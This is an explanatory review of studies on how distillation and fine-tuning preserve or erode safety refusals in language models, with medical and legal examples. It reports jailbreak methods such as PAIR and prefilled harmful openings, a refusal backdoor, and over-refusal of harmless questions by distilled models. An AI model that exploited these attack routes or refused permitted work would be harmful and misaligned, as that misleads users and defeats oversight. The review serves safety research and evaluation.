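Ye and colleagues' on-policy context distillation (February 2026) is the other prominent experiment with a medical prompt. The improvement in Llama-3.1-8B described earlier was in exam performance. The prompt tells the model to be knowledgeable, analyse the options and explain its choice. It has no rule about emergencies, doses or when to send someone to a doctor, so it gave the model no instructions about caution to learn.

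Smaller and weaker models gained more. Llama-3.2-3B went from 59.4% to 66.4% with the prompt and 76.3% after distillation, which put it level with the larger Llama. The students trained on thousands of questions from the same exam collection, which may explain why they outperformed their teachers. The advantage of on-policy training is less certain. Llama-3.1-8B reached 75.2% with ordinary context distillation and 76.7% with the on-policy version, a difference that could be due to chance with 500 test questions. The researchers also averaged the three best checkpoints (saved versions) of each trained model, which slightly inflates the trained models' scores.

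The largest gain came on the study's "safety" task, which measures how well a model classifies hateful text rather than how safely it behaves. Llama-3.2-3B scored 30.7% without the prompt and 83.1% after distillation. The first score is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the model may often have failed to answer in the required format.

One of the study's side results is more useful for specialist models. When the researchers distilled the "safety" prompt from a 7B model into a 3B one, training the student on its own answers (on-policy) did less damage to its unrelated medical knowledge than training it on the teacher's text. The on-policy student scored about four points higher on the medical questions.

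### Reasoning from rules that are no longer there

In 2024, OpenAI developed a different approach, deliberative alignment, for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The method trains them to recall the relevant safety rules in that reasoning and apply them, even though the rules no longer appear in the prompt. GPT-5's training on safe completions, described earlier, follows the same pattern.

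*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes the steps of deliberative alignment. Each training request carries a label such as self-harm or privacy. A reasoning model receives the request with the rules for that category and writes its reasoning and an answer. A second model filters out bad examples. The developer then deletes the rules and fine-tunes the student model to produce the reasoning and the answer from the request alone. Reinforcement learning often follows. OpenAI used a reasoning model as both teacher and student, but other researchers have used the method to teach weaker models that don't normally reason at length.

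A stronger teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. Pathmanathan and Huang tested combinations of seven teachers and six students. Larger teachers gave safer answers themselves, but some were poor at making particular students safe, even when both models were derived from the same one. Weak teachers reduced students' general ability the most. Qwen2.5-14B lost 48% to 57% of its performance after training on the reasoning of a teacher with only 1.5 billion weights. Developers who distill from a small safe model to save money could therefore end up with a much less capable student.

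The students also kept some of their old behaviour. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had produced an unsafe answer on a single try produced safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers were statistically closer to what the student would have written before training, so the researchers picked the answer whose internal activations least resembled the original model's. This reduced attack success by about 28% to 35% relative to a single answer, depending on the test. However, the method generates eight times as much text per question, and average scores dropped by 7.6% on a mathematics test and 11.4% on a knowledge test. It also requires running the unsafe original alongside the new model.

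Anyone approving a medical model should ask each dangerous question many times, because a model that answers a question safely in five of eight tries will, more often than not, pass a test that asks it only once.

### Rules or cases

Written rules handle some requests badly, however well a model remembers them. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who wants students to attack a practice website run by the class. A rule against helping with cyberattacks would lead a model to refuse. A lawyer consults precedents as well as statutes, and the researchers wanted to find out whether example cases would help a model in the same way.

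The researchers first put the guidance in the prompt, either as a long list of detailed rules or as a few simple rules with illustrative cases. They then attacked the models with PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. Both kinds of guidance made Llama-3-8B much easier to attack. It complied with 44.4% of the requests with no guidance, 78.3% with the detailed rules and 72.2% with the simple rules and cases. For Deepthought-8B, a model that reasons before it answers, compliance fell from 84.0% to 55.8% with the detailed rules and 48.4% with the simple rules and cases. The detailed rules also made all the models less helpful on safe requests.

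Training gave steadier results. The researchers fine-tuned both models on 500 harmful requests, using reasoning based either on detailed rules or on cases. Under the same attack, Llama-3-8B complied 38.0% of the time after training on rules and 30.5% after training on cases. Deepthought-8B's rates were nearly the same as each other, at 79.9% and 78.6%. Training Deepthought-8B to refuse with one fixed sentence lowered its rate to 51.4% but made it much less helpful.

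The full method replaces the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gains a point for refusing with some reasoning, and gets nothing for refusing without any. A penalty keeps it close to the original model. Attack success on Llama-3-8B fell to 20.4%, and the share of safe requests it answered rose from 88.0% to 89.1%. Attacks on Deepthought-8B still succeeded 76.2% of the time.

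The version with cases did better, but it also had far fewer rules, so part of the benefit could come from brevity. The reward for reasoning is also crude, since any reasoning at all earns the point. Still, the idea suits medicine and law, where professionals already learn from cases. A rule on lethal doses could come with separate examples of a nurse checking a chart, a parent with an open bottle and a person who sounds suicidal. Jin and colleagues tested only general safety, so it is unknown whether such a casebook would work better than a code of medical rules.

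### The safety tax

Safety training can make a model worse at reasoning, a loss that Tiansheng Huang and colleagues named the "safety tax" in 2025. This loss matters a great deal for specialist models because people use them for their skill at hard problems, and a programmer won't keep using a careful model that can no longer write working code.

One explanation is that safety data often come from another model or from people, whose style differs from the student's. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, put this in terms of KL divergence. Let p be the student's original distribution of answers to a request, α the probability that one of those answers passes a safety filter, and p⁺ the distribution of the answers that do pass. For any distribution r made up only of answers that pass the filter,

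KL(r || p) = −ln α + KL(r || p⁺)

The first term is the minimum divergence needed to make the student safe. It is 1.61 nats if 20% of the student's answers pass and only 0.01 if 99% do. The second term is zero only when the training answers are distributed like the student's own safe answers. Using an outside teacher usually increases this term, so the student has to move further than safety requires. The researchers acknowledge that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee better reasoning, but it is a reason to prefer training on the student's own answers.

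In ThinkSafe, a frozen copy of the student model writes all the training answers. For harmful requests the copy gets an extra instruction to refuse, and for harmless ones it answers normally. A guard model discards unsafe answers, and the student trains on the rest without the instruction. On Qwen3-4B, the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark fell from 38.2% to 9.6%, while average reasoning accuracy rose from 74.5% to 77.2%.

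The instruction to refuse is essential. When the researchers left it out, they kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes that filter about 3% of the time, so the training set filled up with requests the model already handled safely, and Qwen3-8B gained nothing from training on it.

Matching the teacher's size to the student's didn't prevent the loss in reasoning ability. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score dropped by 22.6 points when it trained on safety answers from a DeepSeek model of about the same size. A hospital or law firm therefore has reason to be wary of ready-made safety data, even from a model that looks comparable to its own.

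Researchers disagree about whether on-policy training reduces the tax further. The next table shows Lee and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-0.6B. Safety failures are the average of three harmful-answer rates and one over-refusal rate, and the hours for ThinkSafe include the time spent writing the data.

| Method | Safety failures (%) | Reasoning (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
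| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL term on harmless requests | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |

On these figures, on-policy distillation is slightly better than plain ThinkSafe and takes about 12 times as long. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reported a larger benefit in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. Averaged over five models, their on-policy method beat their own version of ThinkSafe by 4.0 points on a combined safety score and 3.0 points on reasoning.

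The teacher's instruction probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues gave the teacher one simple instruction to refuse. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 candidates and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained each of three models with three of the instructions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In each model, instructions that worked better on the teacher produced safer students. Measuring an instruction's success rate needs no training, so developers could do it before distilling a policy.

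Fu and colleagues also explain why training on whole answers may waste effort. They compared a safety-prompted model with the original, token by token, on answers to harmful requests. The two differed most in the first ten tokens, where an answer opens with a word like "Sure" or begins to refuse, and much less after the thirtieth. Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so most of the training signal comes from tokens that have little to do with whether the model refuses. On-policy distillation puts more weight on tokens where the teacher's and student's predictions differ.

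Shang and colleagues likewise found that on-policy distillation was better for passing on safety from pretraining. Students trained on text the teacher wrote could end up less robust than students given only the usual safety training.

Programming ability held up fairly well in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. The average score with on-policy training was 8.7 points higher than with ThinkSafe on one coding test and 0.4 points lower on another. Both tests check whether short programs give the right output, so a program can pass them and still have a flaw that lets an attacker into the database.

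A model can have a low average attack success rate and still have serious weaknesses. After this training, jailbreak prompts written by people succeeded against Qwen3-8B in only 0.7% of attempts. But each harmful request was tested with many different jailbreaks, and at least one worked for 61.6% of the requests. The second figure is more useful when deciding whether to deploy a model, because an attacker can keep trying. On-policy training protected three of the five models less well against PAIR than ThinkSafe did.

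### Changing only a few tokens

If a decision to refuse depends on a small number of tokens, training could target only those tokens. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) tried this with only 100 harmful requests. Its teacher is a copy of the model with a refusal direction added to its internal activations, and it follows no written rules. This direction separates harmful from harmless requests and influences whether the model refuses. Adding it makes the copy refuse everything, including harmless requests.

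The researchers compared the copy's token probabilities with the original model's and picked the 50 tokens whose probability the refusal direction raised most consistently. These were openings such as "Sorry" in short samples and included words such as "illegal" and "harmful" in longer ones. Training then applied the reverse KL loss to those 50 tokens only. On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and general ability went from 68.9% to 69.2%. The gains on two Llama models were smaller.

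Training a student on a teacher that refuses everything takes little compute and does little damage to other abilities, but it teaches a much narrower behaviour than a policy does. The student can't learn from such a teacher how to ask when the last dose was, or how to explain what a divorcing client must disclose. The main experiments also don't test for over-refusal, which is the first thing to check after this kind of training.

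SafeSteer and ThinkSafe both need a student that can already refuse. SafeSteer amplifies the student's refusals with the refusal direction, and ThinkSafe elicits them with an instruction. Most chat models can refuse, but a specialist model built directly from a base model may not be able to.

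## Experiments that distil from a safe teacher on harmless data

Most distillation has nothing to do with safety. A hospital that wants a small model to run on its own computers would probably send a large chat model thousands of routine clinical questions and train the small one on the answers. Because the questions are harmless, the training data would contain no refusals. A low loss on this data doesn't guarantee that the small model will pick up any of the large one's caution, or even keep the safeguards it already had.

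### Three chat models trained on everyday instructions

In September 2026, Budathoki and colleagues tested whether students keep their safeguards. They used LoRA to distil three chat models into smaller ones from the same families. The training data was 11,435 harmless instructions from the public Dolly collection, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the loss compared the student with Dolly's reference answers, and the other half was the forward KL from the teacher.

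Each student trained in two formats. One was the model's chat template, which surrounds each message with control tokens that mark who is speaking. The other presented the same text under plain headings. The main tests always used the chat template, as a deployed model would. The table shows attack success rates on two collections of harmful requests.

| Student | Test | Original (%) | Distilled without chat template (%) | Distilled with chat template (%) |
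|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

All three students became less safe when trained with the chat template. Without it, Gemma and Qwen stayed within about three points of where they started. The damage varied widely between tests, so a developer who checked Gemma only on HarmBench would have missed most of it.

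Llama's 29.8% looks doubtful. With reverse KL instead of forward KL, the same student trained without the template scored 12.6%, almost exactly its original rate. Putting half of the training examples into the chat template also lowered the rate, to 23.1%, although more chat-formatted text made Gemma steadily worse.

Training without the template also taught the students less. Llama's average Rouge-L score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 without the template and to 29.0 with it. These students may have kept their safeguards because they changed less. Budathoki and colleagues reject that explanation because Llama trained directly on the reference answers, in the chat template, learned more than the student distilled without the template and was still safer on HarmBench. But that comparison depends on the doubtful 29.8%.

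### When teacher and student use different templates

The researchers then applied the chat template to the input of only one of the two models. For example, the teacher might receive a question in plain text while the student received it in the chat format.

| Who used the chat template | Llama on HarmBench (%) | Gemma on SORRY-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original student, before distillation | 12.2 | 16.0 |
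| Neither | 29.8 | 19.2 |
| Teacher only | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Student only | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Both | 39.8 | 51.4 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, because it determines the inputs on which the student's weights change. The figures support this only weakly. Across both models and both tests, giving the template to the student alone raised attack success by 1.2 to 2.3 points over the original, while giving it to the teacher alone changed it by less than one point. The large losses came when the teacher and student both used it. If the student's template were enough, the student-only results should be much closer to those in the bottom row.

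The student's format does seem to matter when there is no teacher. Gemma trained directly on the reference answers, in the chat template, complied with 53.2% of SORRY-Bench requests. Adding a teacher that read plain text reduced this to 18.3%. Either that teacher protected the student's refusals, or its conflicting predictions kept the student from learning much. The mixed pairs have only safety scores, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

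The teachers may also have been less safe than they sound. The detailed results describe them as fine-tuned, and in a separate experiment, fine-tuning the larger Gemma in the chat template raised its attack success on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If the teachers for distillation had the same training, Gemma's student was learning from a model that no longer refused many harmful requests.

Leaving out the chat template in training may partly shift the damage to plain-text prompts, which the usual tests don't cover. On these prompts, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 19.9% to 41.0% after distillation without the template. Qwen's rose from 44.9% to 57.7%, slightly worse than after training with the template. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without its chat template, just as they can delete its system prompt.

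*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (Lyu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) began the interest in templates. It reports experiments that trained chat models on school maths problems without a teacher. When training and testing used the same plain chat template, fine-tuning raised the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2.75% to 11.0%. When both included Meta's recommended safety prompt, the rate rose from zero to 18.1%, so a safety prompt in the training data made the model more vulnerable. Training without the prompt and adding it only for the test gave a rate of 1.1%, but maths accuracy was 3.5 points lower.

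Changing the template alone was not enough. The model trained on the plain chat template complied with 20.5% of harmful requests when tested with a different chat template and no safety prompt. The remedy Lyu and colleagues recommend therefore still depends on a runtime prompt.

Budathoki and colleagues used only general instructions, so nobody knows whether medical, legal or coding data would have the same effect. The effect of coding data is the hardest to predict because code contains many formatting marks of its own.

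### Passing on caution through science answers

Student models can also become more or less cautious depending on their teacher. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios that each end in a decision. One copy learned to accept a risk of harm to people when that helped it reach its goal, and another learned to avoid the risk. These copies then taught student models using ordinary science questions.

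On ManagerBench, a test that sets an operational goal against a stated risk to people, the first copy avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the second 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the unmodified model. The two copies performed about equally well on general knowledge and reasoning.

Every teacher then answered the same science and technology questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to questions that all the teachers could solve. None of the data contained a harmful request or a refusal. Yet Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm 58.7% of the time after training on the cautious teacher's answers and 31.0% after training on the other teacher's. For Granite-4.1-8B, from a different family, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. So training on these answers passed most of the difference between the teachers on to the students.

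Tang and Yen traced part of the effect to particular tokens. At about 2% of positions, the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens, often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those positions out of the loss cut the gap between the Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 points and the gap between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently shrink the gap. This fits the coverage argument, because a student can learn caution from harmless text wherever caution changes the teacher's words. But nobody reading the answers would notice the caution, and a safety filter would find nothing to remove.

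The students showed no consistent difference in refusals on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench, but their two teachers barely differed either, complying with 30.7% and 31.4% of SORRY-Bench requests. The result therefore doesn't rule out that refusals can pass through harmless data.

The cautious teacher's students were also less willing to take practical action when only property was at risk, which resembles over-refusal. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, whose three Granite students hardly differed. When students wrote the answers themselves and the Qwen teachers only scored them, the gaps fell to between seven and nine points. A hospital that chose a careful teacher might benefit, but couldn't predict by how much.

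Refusal may be harder to pass on than a general leaning towards caution because it is rarer and more conditional. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes teachers with a refusal backdoor, meaning that they refuse whenever a hidden trigger appears in the request. The teachers did so almost perfectly. Students that copied their written answers inherited little of this behaviour, while students that copied their token probabilities could inherit substantially more. The trigger is artificial, but a question about lethal doses also calls for a response that most training text never shows. With many commercial models, a developer can see only the written answers and so cannot train a student on the token probabilities.

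There is little evidence from medicine. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, report that a student trained on a medical model's harmless answers responded unsafely to 86% of harmful test requests, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before training. This is a poor test of whether a student inherits its teacher's safety, because the teacher was less safe than the student was before training.

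### Teaching refusals directly

If training on harmless data doesn't reliably teach a student to refuse, a developer could add refusals to the training set. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* shows that this can fail too. The researchers sent about 28,000 risky prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini, trained three students on its replies, and tested them on 3,150 other prompts. Some of the test prompts were in languages missing from the training data, such as Swahili and Javanese.

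Gemma-2-2B's share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Larger size offered no clear protection, because a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters also got worse, by 6.8 points.

The researchers suspected that the teacher's more nuanced replies had made the models less safe. A judge model classed 57.2% of the teacher's replies as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject without crossing the line. After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama's unsafe rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before any training. Gemma's fell to 12.0%, still more than twice its original rate. Removing the boundary answers did not restore the models' maths scores, which had dropped by five to eight points.

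This is awkward for medicine and law, because a good reply to a parent with an open bottle of paracetamol, or to a man who wants to hide savings from a divorce court, is a boundary answer. Deleting such answers might make the student safer on a test of harmful requests but much less useful in a clinic.

Copying finished text may be part of the problem, since Shang and colleagues had better results with on-policy students. Their teacher had only 1.7 billion parameters, yet it made Llama students with three and eight billion more resistant to losing their safeguards in later fine-tuning. However, that teacher had learned safety during pretraining, so on-policy training may not fully explain the result.

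### Learning the reasoning but not the restraint

A student can also copy a teacher's conclusions correctly but explain them badly. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied questions about demographic groups, where a model has to decide whether the right answer depends on a real difference between the groups. For example, ancestry matters for the risk of some diseases, and a Catholic diocese may prefer a Catholic to run its religious education, but a manager hiring a programmer should ignore ethnicity. Chat models often treat all such questions the same way.

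A DeepSeek model received the correct decision for 4,800 questions and wrote a short explanation of each, with instructions not to repeat harmful content. After training on these explanations, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.2%. But in 435 of 1,624 test cases (26.8%), its explanation was more harmful than the original model's. In one case, the trained model correctly allowed a diocese its preference but then added that Catholics have a superior moral understanding.

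The teacher's explanations had such problems on only 2.0% of prompts, so the student can't have copied most of its problems word for word. DeepSeek was also the main judge of harm, which may have made it look like a better teacher than it was. Still, the gap is large, and it appeared even though every training example reached the correct decision.

Giving the teacher stronger safety instructions from the start cut the harmful cases from 435 to 182, but it also lowered accuracy on questions where groups deserve equal treatment from 71.6% to 59.6%. Pan and colleagues preferred to train for accuracy first, then find the explanations that had got worse, have the teacher rewrite them and train the student again. This cut the harmful cases from 435 to 119 and left accuracy at 68.8%.

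That reduction probably overstates how well the method would work on new requests, because the researchers found the 435 cases in the test set and then trained on corrected versions of them. A separate set of 280 open questions from medicine, law, policy and education is more informative. On these questions, the share of answers that handled group differences appropriately rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%. The model's score on handling questions built on a harmful premise also rose, from 69.3% to 90.0%, so it doesn't seem to have reduced refusals by answering everything.

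A test that checks only the final decision, as MedQA does, would have missed the harm in these explanations.

### Released reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compared chat models with reasoning models, including four that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model. The table gives averages for the chat models and the distilled ones. In the privacy test, the prompt contained personal details and three examples that encouraged the model to disclose them.

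| Measure | Chat models (%) | Distilled reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of continuations | 17.7 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9 | 10.5 |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5 | 32.0 |
| Questions about events after training refused | 24.5 | 8.2 |
| Personal details disclosed | 96.5 | 49.7 |

Toxicity hardly changed, and privacy improved greatly. Refusals got worse in two ways. The distilled models declined many harmless questions about right and wrong, and they more often answered questions about events they couldn't know about. The second change may be more dangerous in a medical model, because it would affect questions about a new drug or a recent recall. On a separate set of harmful requests, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%.

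These results suggest that training on a reasoning teacher's output failed to give a base model the safeguards that ordinary chat training provides. They don't show that distillation removed safeguards, because DeepSeek built the students from base models. The chat models in the comparison are closely related to the students but were not their starting points. Kini and colleagues also had no control over what the training data contained.

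They propose KL divergence from the chat model as a warning sign. For the smallest distilled model, it was about 357 on the toxicity prompts and only 12 on the questions about recent events. Yet average toxicity barely rose, while refusals of unanswerable questions fell by two-thirds. KL divergence adds up over every token, so it can be large for a long, harmless continuation and small for a short, confident wrong answer.

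## Experiments on domain fine-tuning and on retraining that protects safeguards

A chat model can lose some of its refusals through ordinary fine-tuning, without a teacher model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on collections of everyday instructions for one epoch (a single pass through the data). They sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, one of these collections, the share of answers rated 5 rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

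Safeguards against requests about malware, fraud and economic harm were consistently among the worst affected, which is a particular concern for legal and coding models. Higher learning rates and smaller batches tended to do more damage.

### Refusals that depend on the first few tokens

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this shallow alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made each answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already complete a refusal and lacked only the tendency to start one.

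When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued with harmful content 42.1% of the time. Fine-tuning can therefore undo a refusal by changing the probabilities of the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on a medical data set in which every answer opens with the diagnosis might do this by accident.

The researchers tested this explanation by protecting the opening tokens during fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the usual update at position t by

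wₜ = 2σ(βₜ[log p₀(yₜ) − log pθ(yₜ)])

where p₀ is the original chat model, pθ is the model in training, yₜ is the training token and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two models agree and the weight is 1. Suppose training has made a token ten times as likely as it was originally. With β = 2, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, the weight drops to 0.02 and the token hardly moves any further. With β = 0.1, the setting for everything after the fifth token, it is still 0.89.

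Ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries raised Llama-2's attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%, and fine-tuning on database queries raised it to 15.4%. With the constraint, the rate was 3.2% after fine-tuning on either task, and the model's task scores were less than two points lower. On school maths, the constraint lowered accuracy by 4.3 points and prevented only a very small loss of safety. Gemma-1.1-7B hardly needed protecting, since its attack success rate never exceeded 2.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same three data sets.

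Safety training can also cover later parts of an answer. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2 on ordinary instructions mixed with 256 examples in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal partway through. This cut the success rate of the five-token attack from 42.1% to 2.8%. Preference optimisation trains a model to favour the better of two answers. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that doing this in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version.

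### Results that change with the random seed

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) examined how much these results depend on details that shouldn't matter. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of harmless instructions, repeated each run with five random seeds, and saved the model after each of five epochs. These and some extra runs produced 150 checkpoints.

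Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case, by varying amounts. After four epochs on the Dolly instructions, Llama complied with 73% or 82% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, depending only on the seed. Responses from a single checkpoint also varied. When one model was asked twice to insult Asian students, its first response was a reprimand and its second was xenophobic abuse. A five-point drop in attack success in one run of a new protective method could therefore easily be due to chance.

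In the extra runs, Llama lost far less of its safety when it trained on its own answers to the same questions. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training on unfamiliar answers rather than from updating the weights.

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the earlier study, fine-tuned four models on five harmless data sets. Safety usually got worse in the first epoch or two and then recovered, whereas in the earlier study it never recovered with further epochs. By the last epoch, both models with eight billion weights were about as safe as at the start, and only Llama-3.2-1B was less safe on average.

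The judge model, Llama Guard, also made a serious mistake. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models replied to harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard marked many of these replies as unsafe, although an answer of "B" doesn't help anyone carry out a harmful request. A medical model trained on exam questions could fail a safety test for the same reason.

### Three small models in medicine, law and finance

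*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) is the largest of these studies to use professional data. It covers every combination of three small chat models, three fields, two versions of the data, four training methods and three random seeds, for a total of 216 runs. The healthcare data were medical exam questions and questions about research papers, the legal data were court holdings and contract clauses, and the finance data were questions and news sentences.

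Each model then received 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with no jailbreaks, and the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which language models often answer fluently but wrongly. The table shows the results of plain LoRA fine-tuning on the unaltered data.

| Model and training | Attack success (%) | Factual accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 1.5 | 53.1 |
| Healthcare | 11.8 | 46.2 |
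| Law | 2.2 | 52.3 |
| Finance | 4.3 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, original | 8.5 | 43.4 |
| Healthcare | 13.3 | 40.8 |
| Law | 10.2 | 45.6 |
| Finance | 11.2 | 45.6 |

Across these two models and both versions of the data, attack success rose by 3.3 points on average. The largest increase was 10.3 points, for Gemma in healthcare. Gemma's factual accuracy fell by about seven points in healthcare, while Llama's rose by about two in law and finance. The second version of the data, which contained misleading statements and some contradictions, made no consistent difference. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 requests even before training, so training could not reduce its refusals.

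Paramkusham calls the increase in attack success modest, and on average it is, but Gemma went from answering three of the 200 requests to about 24. Some of those answers may be harmless, because the test counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, and much of the healthcare data taught the model to reply with a letter or a "yes". However, the test used plain requests, and jailbreaks might have revealed more damage.

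Fine-tuning on other data can reduce the same model's safety more. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after LoRA training on school maths. The average of 3.3 points is good evidence that fine-tuning on professional data doesn't have to destroy refusals, but a developer can't assume that the next model will keep its refusals equally well.

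### A false collapse caused by an apostrophe

The first version of the 216-run study reported a much more alarming result, a 70% attack success rate for Llama after legal training. Mismatched apostrophes had inflated that rate. A program searched the start of each answer for 24 refusal phrases, including "I'm sorry, but", typed with a straight apostrophe. After training, Llama often wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe, which computers treat as a different character, so the program counted those refusals as harmful answers.

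Paramkusham converted the curly marks to straight ones and rescored the saved answers. The rate after legal training fell from 70.2% to 10.2%, and the three seeds behind that average fell from 84.0%, 49.0% and 77.5% to 10.5%, 12.0% and 8.0%. The original Llama's rate fell from 13.0% to 8.5%, while Gemma's hardly changed. The faulty program had produced a false collapse and made Llama's results appear to vary wildly between seeds.

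Reading twenty of the saved answers would probably have exposed the mistake. Anyone who approves a specialist model based on an automatic score should read at least that many.

### Replay, preference optimisation and merged adapters

The study also compared three ways of adding safety training. Each used text from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies.

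Safety replay mixes safety examples into the domain data. The experiments trained a new LoRA adapter (a pair of thin matrices) on the domain examples, with up to 5,000 of the preferred replies as safety examples. These made up 30% of the healthcare mix but only about 7% of the legal and financial mixes.

Preference optimisation came after domain training. For a request x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, it minimises

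L = −ln σ(β[ln(pθ(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(pθ(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x))])

where p₀ is the chat model before domain training. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

Adapter merging trains one adapter on the domain data and another on safety data, then adds both to the original weights. With B and A as the thin matrices, the merged weights are

W = W₀ + B_domain A_domain + ½ B_safety A_safety

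leaving out each adapter's fixed scaling factor. The developer can train the safety adapter once and reuse it for every field.

The next table gives each method's average effect on Gemma and Llama, compared with plain domain fine-tuning.

| Method | Attack success (points) | Factual accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety replay | +9.6 | −0.5 |
| Preference optimisation | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Adapter merging | +1.3 | −1.9 |

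None of the three made these models safer on average, and replay made them considerably less safe.

The preference optimisation result shows very little, because the training barely worked. The loss stayed at about ln 2 (0.693) throughout, which is the loss of a model that doesn't distinguish the preferred reply from the rejected one. Training was a single pass over only 5,000 pairs at a low learning rate.

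Merging depended heavily on the arithmetic. An earlier version of the program added the thin matrices first and multiplied them afterwards. That produces

(B_domain + ½B_safety)(A_domain + ½A_safety)

which gives the safety update a weight of ¼ instead of ½ and adds two products that mix the adapters. The faulty merge also left out part of the safety adapter. It raised attack success by 9.1 points, compared with 1.3 for the correct one. A developer who tried only the faulty version might have concluded that merging is dangerous.

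### Whether the safety data were to blame

Replay most likely failed because of the text it replayed. Most of the preferred replies in HH-RLHF are helpful answers to ordinary questions rather than refusals, and even in a conversation about something harmful, the preferred reply is only the better of two. Paramkusham tested the safety adapter, trained on this data, without any domain training. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 24.5% for Gemma and from 8.5% to 10.5% for Llama, but fell from 100% to 88% for TinyLlama.

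The healthcare runs support this explanation. Replay's largest increase, 44.7 points, came from Gemma on the unaltered healthcare data, where safety examples made up the largest share of the mix. The healthcare comparison is also easier to interpret because the replay and plain runs had the same number of domain examples, whereas in law and finance the replay runs had more than four times as many.

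Still, the choice of data can't fully explain the attack success rates. Gemma's three replay runs on the unaltered finance data differed only in seed, yet their rates were 2.0%, 15.0% and 69.5%. Three seeds are too few to estimate an average when results vary this much.

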